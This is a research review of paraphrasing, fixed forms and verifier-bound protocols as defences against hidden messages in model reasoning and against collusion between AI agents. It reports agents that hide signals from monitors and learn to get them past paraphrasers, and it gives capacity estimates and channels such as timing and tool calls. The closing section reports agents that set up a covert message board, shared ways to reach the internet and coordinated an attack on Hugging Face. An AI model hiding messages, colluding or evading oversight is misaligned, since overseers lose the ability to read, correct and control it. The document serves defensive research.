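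In October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added 5% to the price, because GPT-3.5 was far cheaper. It added 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 was twice as fast and couldn't start until GPT-4 had finished. The percentages will differ for current models. The delay matters most when someone is waiting for the answer, and it would matter more if the model had to stop many times for a rewrite.

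The loss of quality also depends on the task. Roger and Greenblatt expect it to be negligible for much work in programming, planning, medicine and law, where a strong model's main advantage is insight it can state plainly. They expect a larger loss in poetry or editing text for clarity, where the exact words matter.

### Paraphrasing or answering afresh

The 2023 test compared two kinds of paraphrase. In the plain version, GPT-3.5 received only the answer, with instructions to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. In the context-aware version, it also received the question, with instructions to keep only the information relevant to the question. It could then drop details that served no purpose in the answer, which the plain version required it to keep.

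Knowing the question creates another risk. The paraphraser might ignore the text and solve the problem itself, in which case the developer would pay for GPT-4 and get GPT-3.5's reasoning. To check for this, Roger and Greenblatt compared context-aware paraphrasing with several ways of throwing GPT-4's reasoning away:

- keep only GPT-4's final answer;
- attach the same stock explanation to every final answer;
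- have GPT-3.5 write its own reasoning, then replace its final answer with GPT-4's;
- give GPT-3.5 the final answer as a hint and have it write new reasoning.

Context-aware paraphrasing scored higher than all of these on the mathematics questions and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage. The judge's assessments therefore suggest that the paraphraser passed on useful parts of the stronger model's reasoning.

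### Why a weaker model does the rewriting

A paraphraser as capable as the model that wrote the reasoning might recognize a hidden message and keep it in the new text, either on purpose or because it mistook the message for part of the meaning. A weaker model is less likely to understand such a message, so the developer has more reason to trust it. Using a weaker model depends on paraphrasing being easier than solving the original problem, which is often true.

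A paraphraser can sometimes interpret a text correctly but be unable to write a good replacement. Suppose a model explains an abstract idea with an unusual example. The choice of example could carry information, but a weak paraphraser may be unable to produce another that fits. A large prime number for encryption is even harder to replace. The paraphraser may flag the number as a possible hidden message but have no way to generate a different one.

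In others, the paraphraser can't interpret the text well enough to identify what it can change. Swapping two steps in a computer program may make no difference, or it may break something in another file. A cautious paraphraser will keep the order, along with any message hidden in it. Invented names cause a similar problem, because a weak model may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar abbreviation is real. In one published example, a story was set in a town whose name was six random letters, and the paraphraser kept the name.

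Roger and Greenblatt suggest discouraging such choices before the text reaches the paraphraser. An evaluator could mark down an answer that doesn't use the standard example of an idea, such as the first one in its Wikipedia article, or that uses a prime number from outside the common cryptographic libraries. Strict style rules could reduce the number of free choices in code. These measures make the model do part of the canonicalization itself, by giving it one expected form where it would otherwise have a choice. But the evaluator would also mark down an answer with a better example than Wikipedia's.

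None of this helps if the two models differ too much in capability. If every model too weak to hide messages is also much less capable than the one the developer wants to check, paraphrasing may destroy the reasoning that made the stronger model worth using.

### Messages that the paraphraser misses

A random-looking string can carry many bits at once, so missing even a few of them matters. Roger and Greenblatt estimate the leak for a message of n bits when the paraphraser and the receiver each notice it with probability q. The message gets through if the paraphraser misses it, which has probability 1 − q, and the receiver notices it. If the two events are independent, the remaining capacity is about

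n × q × (1 − q)

For a 30-bit message this gives:

| Chance that each notices the message | Bits that get through per answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.3 |

The paraphraser misses a message that is hard to notice, but the receiver usually misses it too. The leak is largest when each of them notices half of the messages. Even if q, the chance that each notices a message, is tiny, a long message can still leak a substantial amount. For example, a 1,000-bit message with a q of 1% leaks about 10 bits on average.

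The estimate assumes that the receiver is no better at detecting messages than the paraphraser. A receiver set up to look in exactly the right place would detect every message, so n(1 − q) bits would get through. If the paraphraser detects half the messages, that is 15 bits instead of 7.5. The estimate also assumes that the two models detect messages independently. If they tend to miss the same messages, less gets through than the formula predicts.

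Rejecting text that looks suspicious catches some hidden messages, but a writer that can predict the check can evade it by hiding messages only in answers that will pass. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 score each answer for strings that could hide a message, and this caught the most blatant methods. They then let the hiding program run the same kind of check on its own answers and replace any suspicious one with an ordinary answer. One method still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspiciousness and only a small loss of quality.

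### Training a paraphraser to expose the code

Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser by reinforcement learning for the reasoning about coin flips in which code words stood for heads and tails. The receiver knew all the code words and the sentinel knew none. The paraphraser's reward had three terms, with each model scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- gap term = −(steganographic gap, measured with the paraphrase)
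- drop term = −max(0, receiver with original − receiver with paraphrase)
- format term = −1 if the output breaks the required format, otherwise 0

The steganographic gap is how much more the text helps the receiver than the sentinel. A paraphraser penalized only for this gap could delete everything useful, because empty text helps neither and so leaves no gap. The drop term prevents this by penalizing a paraphrase when the receiver gets a question wrong that it got right with the original.

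Suppose that neither model can answer a question without the reasoning, and that the receiver can answer it with the original text. If the format is correct, the paraphraser's options are worth:

| What the paraphraser does | Gap term | Drop term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the code words | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Deletes the results of the flips | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Replaces the code words with "heads" and "tails" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

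Only one of the three avoids a penalty, translating the code into plain words, and the paraphraser learned to do it. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained from reading the reasoning, and the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel didn't get.

| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Share the sentinel missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 3.5 | 93% |
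| Trained without the gap term | 51.2 | 4.5 | 91% |
| Trained with all three terms | 51.1 | 48.0 | 6% |

The training removed nearly all of the sentinel's disadvantage and barely hurt the receiver's performance. The middle row shows that rewarding a paraphraser only for keeping the answers right isn't enough. In the published samples, that paraphraser copied the code words.

This code was easy to break because it had four code words for two states of a coin, the reasoning was little more than a list of results, and the paraphraser was instructed to look for code words. The training also required questions that had known answers and on which the hidden information made a difference. A developer who only suspects that a model is hiding something may not know which questions those are.

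The approach also seems to conflict with the argument for using a weak paraphraser, because this paraphraser had to learn to read the code. The developer therefore has to check that it translates the code rather than passing it on intact.

Anwar and colleagues also reduced the sentinel's disadvantage without rewriting the text, by making the sentinel reason for longer about the original. It then worked out the code words more often by itself.

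### When the content carries the information

*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that information carried by the content of reasoning survives ordinary paraphrasing better than information carried by word choice. Telling the paraphraser what to look for reduced the share of messages recovered intact by 58 to 72 percentage points, but a defender often won't know what to look for. Because content can carry hidden information through a paraphrase, paraphrase invariance doesn't prove that overseers understand the reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* warns that developers could train a model to encode its reasoning in a text's meaning in a way that doesn't match how people would naturally read it.

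A defender who doesn't know the code might try heavier rewriting. The loan summaries described earlier give some idea of how well this works. Anwar and colleagues planted six signals in them, two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. Gentle paraphrasing fully removed only one. Aggressive paraphrasing weakened all four signals in the formatting and wording but barely affected the two in the meaning.

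The aggressive version also biased the decisions toward approval. On summaries with no hidden signal, a model that decided on each loan from the paraphrase approved 74% of the applications it should have approved, up from 71% with the original text. But it rejected only 59% of those it should have rejected, down from 67%. The paraphraser had made exact figures vague or dropped them, which removed evidence of high expenses and of spending that exceeded income. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed most of the damage. Paraphrasing could also cause an overseer to miss warning signs in a model's reasoning, if it makes alarming details sound milder.

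### When the writer trains with the paraphraser

Developers also have to decide whether to use the paraphraser while they train the reasoning model or only afterwards. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes an argument for each. The argument for using it during training is that if the model's reasoning drifts into a private shorthand, the paraphraser will garble it and the model will do worse on its tasks. Training then pushes the model back towards language that the paraphraser doesn't garble.

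But the same training rewards any code that the paraphraser fails to remove. The roadmap cites an experiment in which two models, trained with a paraphraser meant to stop them from colluding, learned to get their messages past it. The roadmap therefore suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only when the model goes into use, so that training can't adapt a code to survive the paraphrasing. However, the model would then have no practice in continuing from paraphrased text, so it might do worse even if it used no code.

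If training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning, the roadmap's fallback is to train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that the second will remove codes adapted to the first. This seems most likely to work for codes that depend on patterns specific to one paraphraser, such as words it tends to leave unchanged.

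## Do reasoning models depend on the exact wording of their reasoning?

Reasoning models probably don't depend much on the exact wording of their reasoning, as far as anyone has measured. Researchers have replaced models' reasoning with paraphrases several times, and accuracy usually fell only slightly. Paraphrasing, which the last section treated as a way to remove hidden messages, can therefore also test how much a model relies on wording. If a model does just as well after the rewrite, it depended little on the original wording. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a rewrite can also damage the reasoning stated in the text or distract the model.

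### The first test

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed paraphrasing as one of several tests of faithfulness. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. The model wrote its reasoning, usually three to six sentences.
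2. A language model reworded the first sentence, the first two, and so on. It didn't receive the question, so it had no reason to steer the text towards the right answer.
3. The original model continued from the reworded beginning and gave its answer.

They didn't reword the whole text at once because its last sentences almost always state the answer. A paraphrase would keep that answer, and the model would repeat it even if the paraphrase had lost other information.

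Accuracy after rewording the reasoning closely matched the original on almost every set of questions. In another test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit, so the model didn't gain just from having more text to process before answering.

On most of the questions, though, a code could not have helped much, because reasoning itself helped little. Reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but by less than 5 points on six other sets, and lowered it on the eighth. Most of the evidence therefore comes from AQuA. The model also predates today's reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length, giving a code more opportunity to develop.

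### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger of Anthropic tested a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a different way:

1. An early version of the model solved mathematics problems, and Roger collected 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led to correct answers.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them, following rules for a standard format.
3. Roger trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
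4. Both copies solved 1,500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and wrote their own reasoning.

If the original reasoning had relied on a code in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, because its examples would have lacked the coded steps. Instead, the two copies were almost equally accurate. Roger also tried several variations:

| What the copy learned from | Accuracy on MATH |
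|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the full text | Very close to the originals |
| Paraphrases made in separate chunks | Slightly lower |
| Text with 5% of the words dropped | Slightly lower |
| Text with 20% of the words dropped | Much lower |
| No reasoning | Poor |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 | Poor |

The last two rows show that the model needed the content of its reasoning, which added more than 50 points. The small loss with chunked paraphrases is weak evidence of a code, because those paraphrases varied more in style and Roger did not filter out the ones much longer or shorter than the original, although he did in the main test.

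Dropping words should break a fragile code, but it also damages ordinary text. Roger tried this on a weaker base model and found no significant difference between dropping words from the originals and from the paraphrases. That result is consistent with there being no code, but it may only show that base models have trouble learning from damaged text.

### Could the code survive in another form?

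Critics pointed out that a code can survive paraphrasing if the paraphraser changes it consistently. Suppose Claude uses a numbered list to record a "yes" and a bulleted list to record a "no". If the paraphraser always turns numbers into bullets and bullets into dashes, a new copy trained on the paraphrases can learn the altered code and do as well as before.

Roger replied that the paraphraser had made much of the formatting uniform and that random sampling had varied the rest. From reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they must have broken at least 20% of any link between wording and hidden content. The most accuracy that a code could account for is then

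accuracy lost after paraphrasing ÷ share of the code broken

Roger put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a measured loss of about 1.4 points. Even 7 points is small compared with the 50 or more that reasoning added.

The limit is rough because the 20% is an impression rather than a measurement. The calculation also assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, but a code that repeats each message could lose a fifth of its symbols and still work. A slightly larger loss would change the conclusion. At 5 points, the limit would be 25, and Roger said such a result for a new model would be very concerning.

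The task matters too. Claude had plenty of room to reason about the mathematics problems, so it was under little pressure to compress or hide its steps. A model under pressure to write less, or to avoid certain thoughts, might behave differently.

Anwar and colleagues say that Anthropic later used the method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. They object that equal scores could mean either that the model had no code or that the paraphraser failed to destroy it. In their loan summaries, signals carried by the meaning survived even aggressive paraphrasing, which is a reason to take the objection seriously. A developer can partly answer it by running the test on a model known to use a code.

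### Trying the test on a known code

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to reason badly in three ways on three kinds of puzzle. One version replaced numbers and key terms with words from a codebook. Another wrote about an unrelated puzzle and then gave the right answer. The third received the answer in advance and wrote reasoning to justify it.

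They then changed the reasoning and measured how much less likely the model became to give the same answer. If p is the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and p′ the probability after a paraphrase, then

paraphrasability = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

The score is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 as p′ approaches zero. Two similar scores measure the effect of removing the reasoning (necessity) and of replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length (substantivity), with the sign reversed so that a large effect gives a positive score. Together they should distinguish the different kinds of reasoning:

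| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Encoded in the wording | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Done internally, behind irrelevant text | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Written to justify a known answer | About 0 | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

Paraphrasability distinguished the codebook version from the healthy one on all three puzzles. But the difference was clearest early in training and later shrank, most noticeably on one puzzle, so a developer who tested only the finished model could miss it.

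The formula also magnifies small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 98% gives a score of −0.34, almost the same as the −0.36 for a fall from 90% to 80%. It therefore makes sense to compare the score with a healthy model's, as Liu and colleagues did, rather than with a fixed threshold.

### When the text already states the answer

Liu and colleagues paraphrased complete reasoning, which can let the model copy the final answer from the paraphrase, a problem that Lanham and colleagues had tried to avoid. The codebook Liu and colleagues used disguised the numbers, so a paraphrase could easily disrupt the answer too. With a subtler code, the reasoning might state the answer plainly, and the model could then copy it even if the paraphrase had removed every hidden step.

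*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely accuracy depends on whether the answer is already in the text. The researchers cut off the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B at different points and made it answer immediately. The problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Share of reasoning kept | Kept text contains the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
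| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

Shuffling the sentences of the complete reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any of the four models tested, because the sentence with the answer was still intact. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning. A model can therefore still answer correctly after heavy editing of its finished reasoning, even if it needed the original wording to find the answer. The tests by Lanham and by Roger are more informative because the model still had to reason after the rewrite.

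Deleting the reasoning lowered the four models' scores on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 points. He and colleagues prove that such a loss is unavoidable for some tasks, because they need more sequential steps than a model can perform without writing. They also trained small models to combine a long series of operations. These models solved every problem with their reasoning, but without its content they were right about 1.7% of the time, the same as guessing among the 60 possible results.

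The proof holds even if no one can read the reasoning. It shows that the text carries necessary steps, but not whether those steps are in its plain meaning or its exact wording.

Some computation does not appear in the text, so no rewrite can remove it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8% by putting the numbers from 1 to 100 before each answer.

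### Rewriting while the model reasons

In Roger's main experiment, the new copies reasoned without interruption, so it didn't test rewriting during the reasoning itself. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, such rewriting could give some confidence that a model isn't using encoded reasoning, if the paraphraser is added only after training and doesn't reduce performance.

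A loss of accuracy after paraphrasing would be much harder to interpret. In an exploratory test, Roger asked Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, as a paraphraser might require, but left the text unchanged. Accuracy on MATH still fell by 7 points. A developer who found the same loss with a paraphraser might therefore have measured only the distraction of writing in blocks. A fair comparison would use a model that writes in the same blocks without paraphrasing. Training the model to use blocks beforehand might also remove the distraction.

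Open models mostly recover when someone changes their reasoning partway through, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They interrupted nine models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through their reasoning. One of their seven changes paraphrased everything the model had written so far. Others inserted random characters, an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia or a false mathematical fact. They then had the model continue from the altered text eight times and checked whether most of its answers were right.

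Accuracy stayed high overall, but paraphrasing lowered it more consistently than any other change. This is surprising, since the paraphrase was supposed to keep the meaning and the false fact was not. Paraphrasing probably lowered accuracy because it removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in normal reasoning but only 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences.

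Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less on average after a paraphrase. On logic puzzles, adding "Wait" after the paraphrase raised the share of problems with mostly correct answers by 3 points when the change came early, but by almost nothing when it came late. This suggests that accuracy fell partly because the models checked their work less. They had done that checking visibly in their reasoning, so this part of the loss is not evidence that the wording contained a hidden code.

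Roger's paraphraser made a related mistake. In one published example, Claude had correctly calculated −2 and then wrote "hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase began with "This is wrong." A developer who wants to measure the effect of wording should therefore check that the paraphraser doesn't turn doubts into assertions.

Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue one another's reasoning. Most of the open model QwQ-32B's answers were right on 99.3% of problems when it continued its own text, and on 98.4% when it continued text from a much smaller model. If QwQ-32B relied on a private code in its own text, the gap should have been larger. This evidence is limited because the switch came 30% of the way through the reasoning, which left QwQ-32B plenty of room to work out the answer again.

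### Do models notice the changes?

A model that notices an edit to its reasoning might suspect a test and change its behaviour, which would make the result misleading. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, notice such edits. The researchers altered half of the reasoning samples and asked the models which ones had changed.

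The models were usually only slightly better than chance at detecting edits, even though the researchers warned them in the instructions that someone might have edited the text. Early experiments without the warning found no ability to detect edits. When the researchers paraphrased the first half of the reasoning and let the model continue, its judgements were often no better than chance. The models were also about as good at detecting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they don't seem to be especially sensitive to their own style.

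In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models how one step had changed and asked them to find it. The models found an inserted, irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions, but found a paraphrased step only a few percent of the time.

These results make it less likely that suspicion distorted the paraphrasing tests. They may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which the researchers couldn't test because outsiders can't insert altered reasoning into them. A model can also respond to a change without noticing it, as the loss of doubt after paraphrasing shows.

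### When the language drifts

Reinforcement learning can gradually change how a model writes, because the reward often depends only on the final answer. Researchers call this language drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the example of a small model that wrote about the cost of a dog when its calculation used the cost of grooming the dog. A paraphraser that read the words literally could convey the wrong meaning. Accuracy might then fall because the model depended on its own use of words, even though its reasoning contained no hidden information.

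Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from human language, which measures how poorly the model's probabilities match what people would write. They prove that training on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on drift, but reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not. Such reinforcement learning does not necessarily cause much drift.

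Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can achieve. Their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning must be less accurate. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that becomes more certain of the right one drifts further from human language even if it reasons in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift because the same reasoning now leads to a different answer.

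Researchers trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics, both by reinforcement learning and on worked examples. Other models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than training on examples did, but made almost no difference for Qwen.

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to learn a new task. This is plausible, but three small models and one set of problems aren't enough to establish it.

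Larger models may already depend on unusual wording in parts of their reasoning. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study in which removing illegible passages from the reasoning of leading models considerably lowered their accuracy. Roger's result for an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore can't replace a test of a newer model.

Drift also went in different directions in different training runs. Identical copies of the same Llama or Gemma model were worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. A paraphraser that handles one model's reasoning well might therefore garble the reasoning of another that started out identical and trained on the same problems.

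## Can rewriting messages between AI agents prevent collusion?

Rewriting messages between AI agents can disrupt a signal they already use, but it doesn't reliably prevent collusion, because agents that keep interacting can learn signals that survive the rewriting. Restricting messages to a format that leaves agents few choices has worked better in tests, but it makes negotiation and explanation harder. Agents can also signal through their actions, which no rule about text covers.

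### What changes when the reader is another agent

Agents collude when they coordinate in ways that break the rules their system's designer intended. A collusion signal is any feature of an agent's behaviour that would look ordinary to an overseer but that another agent uses to collude.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers submit bids. If the agents secretly agree on who wins each round, they can all charge more while each bid looks reasonable on its own. They could signal the winner through the phrasing of a bid, its timing or the order of their queries. Naming one of eight suppliers takes only 3 bits, so a leak of 3 bits per kilobyte, which Roger and Greenblatt considered too small for most hidden reasoning, could be enough to rig a tender.

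Agents can also start with shared conventions. In a test described in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, two copies of GPT-4 each had to name an encoding scheme without communicating, and they chose the same simple scheme up to 56% of the time. Agents that repeatedly work together also get feedback, because they find out whether their joint task succeeded. If different companies run the agents, no single overseer can inspect them all.

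Agents can collude without any wish to deceive. Suppose an agent scores 10 for honest work, gains 3 by colluding and loses 5 if an overseer detects the collusion. Colluding then scores 8 if detected and 13 if not, so training on that score favours secrecy.

### Early doubts about paraphrasing

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* argued in 2024 that a paraphraser between agents would be insufficient, mainly because agents can still choose what to say. A paraphraser could change the content as well, but it often lacks the information to do this safely. For example, an agent may change the order of its tasks because of an event that the paraphraser can't observe. The paraphraser can't tell whether the new order is a signal or a necessary part of the plan. If it changes the order anyway, the agents will have different records of what they agreed.

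In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025), Mathew and colleagues tested paraphrasing against agents that could adapt. In some experiments, they trained the agents' models by reinforcement learning. In others, they left those models unchanged and had separate models review the results and revise the agents' instructions. According to Dimgba and Williams in *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), the results showed that neither oversight nor paraphrasing consistently prevented hidden communication.

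### Learning to signal through a paraphraser

More recent agents can learn to signal secretly without training or help from other models. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents responded to a simulated security incident. One agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but was told to keep this secret. It summarized a public report, and the other agent chose a connection to block. Both then learned whether the choice was right. A monitor read every summary and blocked any that seemed to reveal the secret.

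After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents (an OpenAI model from 2026) succeeded an average of 98.8% of the time over ten games, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers removed the receiver's memory of earlier rounds, it scored 26.2% on the same messages. A monitor that reads each message separately also lacks that memory, which helps explain why it let the messages through.

The researchers then had another Sol agent paraphrase the summaries. In one test it rewrote only the final messages of the ten games. In another, it rewrote every message from the first round of three new games.

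| Paraphrasing | Secret identified | Approximate bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Final messages only | 45% | 0.14 |
| From the first round | 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The last column applies Roger and Greenblatt's capacity formula to the 2-bit secret. Paraphrasing removed more than 90% of the information when the agents had not practised with it, but only about a third to three-fifths when they had. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but all three pairs learned to communicate despite the paraphrasing. A defender who tests a paraphraser only on signals that agents developed without it will therefore overestimate how well it works.

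Some paraphrases also changed the facts. One described available logs as being under active review. Such errors weren't the only cause of the lost accuracy, since correct answers also fell from 28 to 12 on 28 messages where both the original and the paraphrase were factually sound.

Since the signals depended on memory, a defender could also clear the agents' histories or change their partners often. But the receiver still identified the secret 95.6% of the time with access to only its last eight rounds, so the defender would have to remove nearly all of the agents' experience, which also helps them with legitimate work.

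### Rewriting only suspicious messages

Paraphrasing every message takes time and causes errors, so a defender might prefer to paraphrase only those that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams measured how much protection this gives up. They hid short messages in answers from two small open models, through the choice of either synonyms or each next token. Another small model paraphrased the answers. The table shows how many of the 104 messages hidden by each method the receiver could no longer recover in full.

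| When the system rewrites | Synonym messages stopped | Token messages stopped | Clean answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags the text | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| When a detector with few false alarms flags it | 1 | 51 | 1 |

With the cautious detector, the same rewriter stopped only one synonym message instead of nearly all of them, because the detector almost never flagged them. The messages used fixed codes, so the first row gives little evidence about agents that learn. That row also counts a message as stopped if the receiver recovered only part of it, and that part may be enough to coordinate.

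Agents can collude without using a secret code that a detector could find. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that coordinated through a series of true statements, each harmless by itself. For example, a supplier's agent might mention that its factory is fully booked until March, and a competitor's agent might take this as an invitation to bid high. A faithful paraphrase would not prevent this, because it would keep the information about the factory.

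### A form with few free choices

A stricter approach is to replace free text with a form. A form with three fields and eight allowed values for each can be filled in 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 ways, so it can carry at most log₂ 512 = 9 bits, including its legitimate content. Roger and Greenblatt estimated an average entropy of 783 bits for Llama 2's free-text answers to everyday requests, which is 87 times as much.

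The limit of 9 bits holds only if the sender has no other choices. If agents can send the three fields in any order, the six possible orders add 2.6 bits. If they can leave fields blank, each field has nine possible values instead of eight, which raises the limit from 9 bits to 9.5. A canonicalizer can remove these extra bits without losing any meaning by sorting the fields and rejecting blanks.

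Nine bits would still be enough for the suppliers to collude, so the protection depends on how many of the 512 forms an agent could send without arousing suspicion. If a program can check two fields against known facts but the third is a matter of judgement, the agent can hide up to 3 bits in the third. If the program can check all three, the agent can't hide anything without sending a form that fails the check.

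In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning against planted instructions. Their agent can keep untrusted text away from its main model by having a separate model, with no access to tools, read the text and answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer limits the text's influence on the main model to 1 bit, while a free-text answer sets no limit.

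*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* compares forms and paraphrasing in tests on small open models. A decoding program tried to work out a hidden state from the agents' messages. The program's advantage is how much more often it was right than if it had always guessed the most likely state.

| Messages | Decoder's advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 31.5 points | 62.5% |
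| Paraphrased text | 24.1 points | 59.7% |
| Fixed form | 0 points | 83.3% |

Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the decoder's advantage, while the form removed all of it. The form also improved task performance, presumably because these tasks suited a fixed format.

### Verifier-bound communication

An agent filling in a form can still signal by choosing among several acceptable answers. The main proposal in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* takes away that choice:

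1. The system encodes the permitted task information in a small, fixed format.
2. If several encodings are acceptable, a public random number selects one. The number comes from a schedule that the agent can't influence, so the agent can't keep drawing until it gets the encoding it wants.
3. A fixed program turns the encoding into a message. The same encoding and random number always give the same text.
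4. The system canonicalizes everything that accompanies the message, such as the order of fields, the precision of numbers and the details of tool calls.
5. It attaches a proof that it followed the rules, and a code that links the message to the earlier conversation.
6. A verifier checks all of this and rejects the message if any check fails. Only accepted messages enter the shared record that other agents use.

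Suppose four of the 512 forms are acceptable given the permitted information. An agent that chooses among them can hide 2 bits in its choice, but it can't hide any if the public random number determines which form is used.

The protocol limits how much the accepted messages T reveal about a secret S to someone who already knows the permitted information A and the random numbers R:

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ Lₜ

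Here Zₜ is the encoding of message t, and Cₜ stands for A, R and the earlier messages. Lₜ is an allowance, in bits, for leaks the protocol doesn't fully prevent, such as those through timing, tool calls or the agents' environment. Both sums run over all the messages, so small leaks add up.

If the encoding depends only on A and R, the first sum is zero. The second sum is harder to establish because the theorem assumes the allowance covers every remaining leak. If the allowance is too low, the real leak can exceed the bound. The guarantee also requires that no message bypasses the verifier and that the verifier and its proofs work correctly.

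In the strictest tests, the decoder did no better than blind guessing, and the estimated leak was at most 0.064 bits. A program that searched for better signals gave the decoder an advantage of up to 5 points, but the worst-case leakage estimate for that search was 2.6 bits, about as much as a free choice among six options. One decoder's failure to read a signal is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The fixed form also reduced the decoder's advantage to zero without any proofs, so these tests can't show how much the proofs add.

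Requiring a proof for every message made a typical turn take 27.5 seconds. When about one message in six needed a proof, turns without one took about a third of a millisecond each, but an agent that could predict which messages needed a proof might misbehave on the rest.

The decoder's advantage also varied widely between tasks. In broader tests with open models, it was about 2 points for summaries and 4 for group decisions, but 35 for both planning and negotiation. Planning and negotiation leave an agent many reasonable things to say, and it's hard to write a fixed rule that chooses among them as well as the agent would.

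### Signals outside the text

Agents can also signal by when and how they act. If an agent can reply in any of eight distinguishable one-second slots, the timing of each reply can carry 3 bits, as much as one field of the form. *AgenticOS* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, lists other channels, including the length of an output and whether the agent calls a tool.

Some of the remedies in *AgenticOS* canonicalize behaviour much as a form canonicalizes text. The system holds requests and releases them in fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes, and limits how often agents can act. These measures add delay, and the system aims only to make the remaining channels small enough to monitor. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to have controlled a covert channel should state how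 much information still gets through.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated extensively through a channel that a message paraphraser would not have covered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in many training runs the company had not enabled communication between agents and had given the agents no internet access. The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they began using it as a message board by leaving files there for one another. In July, OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the server after an outage, but agents soon created a new one by putting messages in directory names.

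Infosecurity Magazine reports that 1,206 agents sent more than 70,000 messages this way. They shared methods for getting internet access and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI, also describe a shared, unsanctioned message board.

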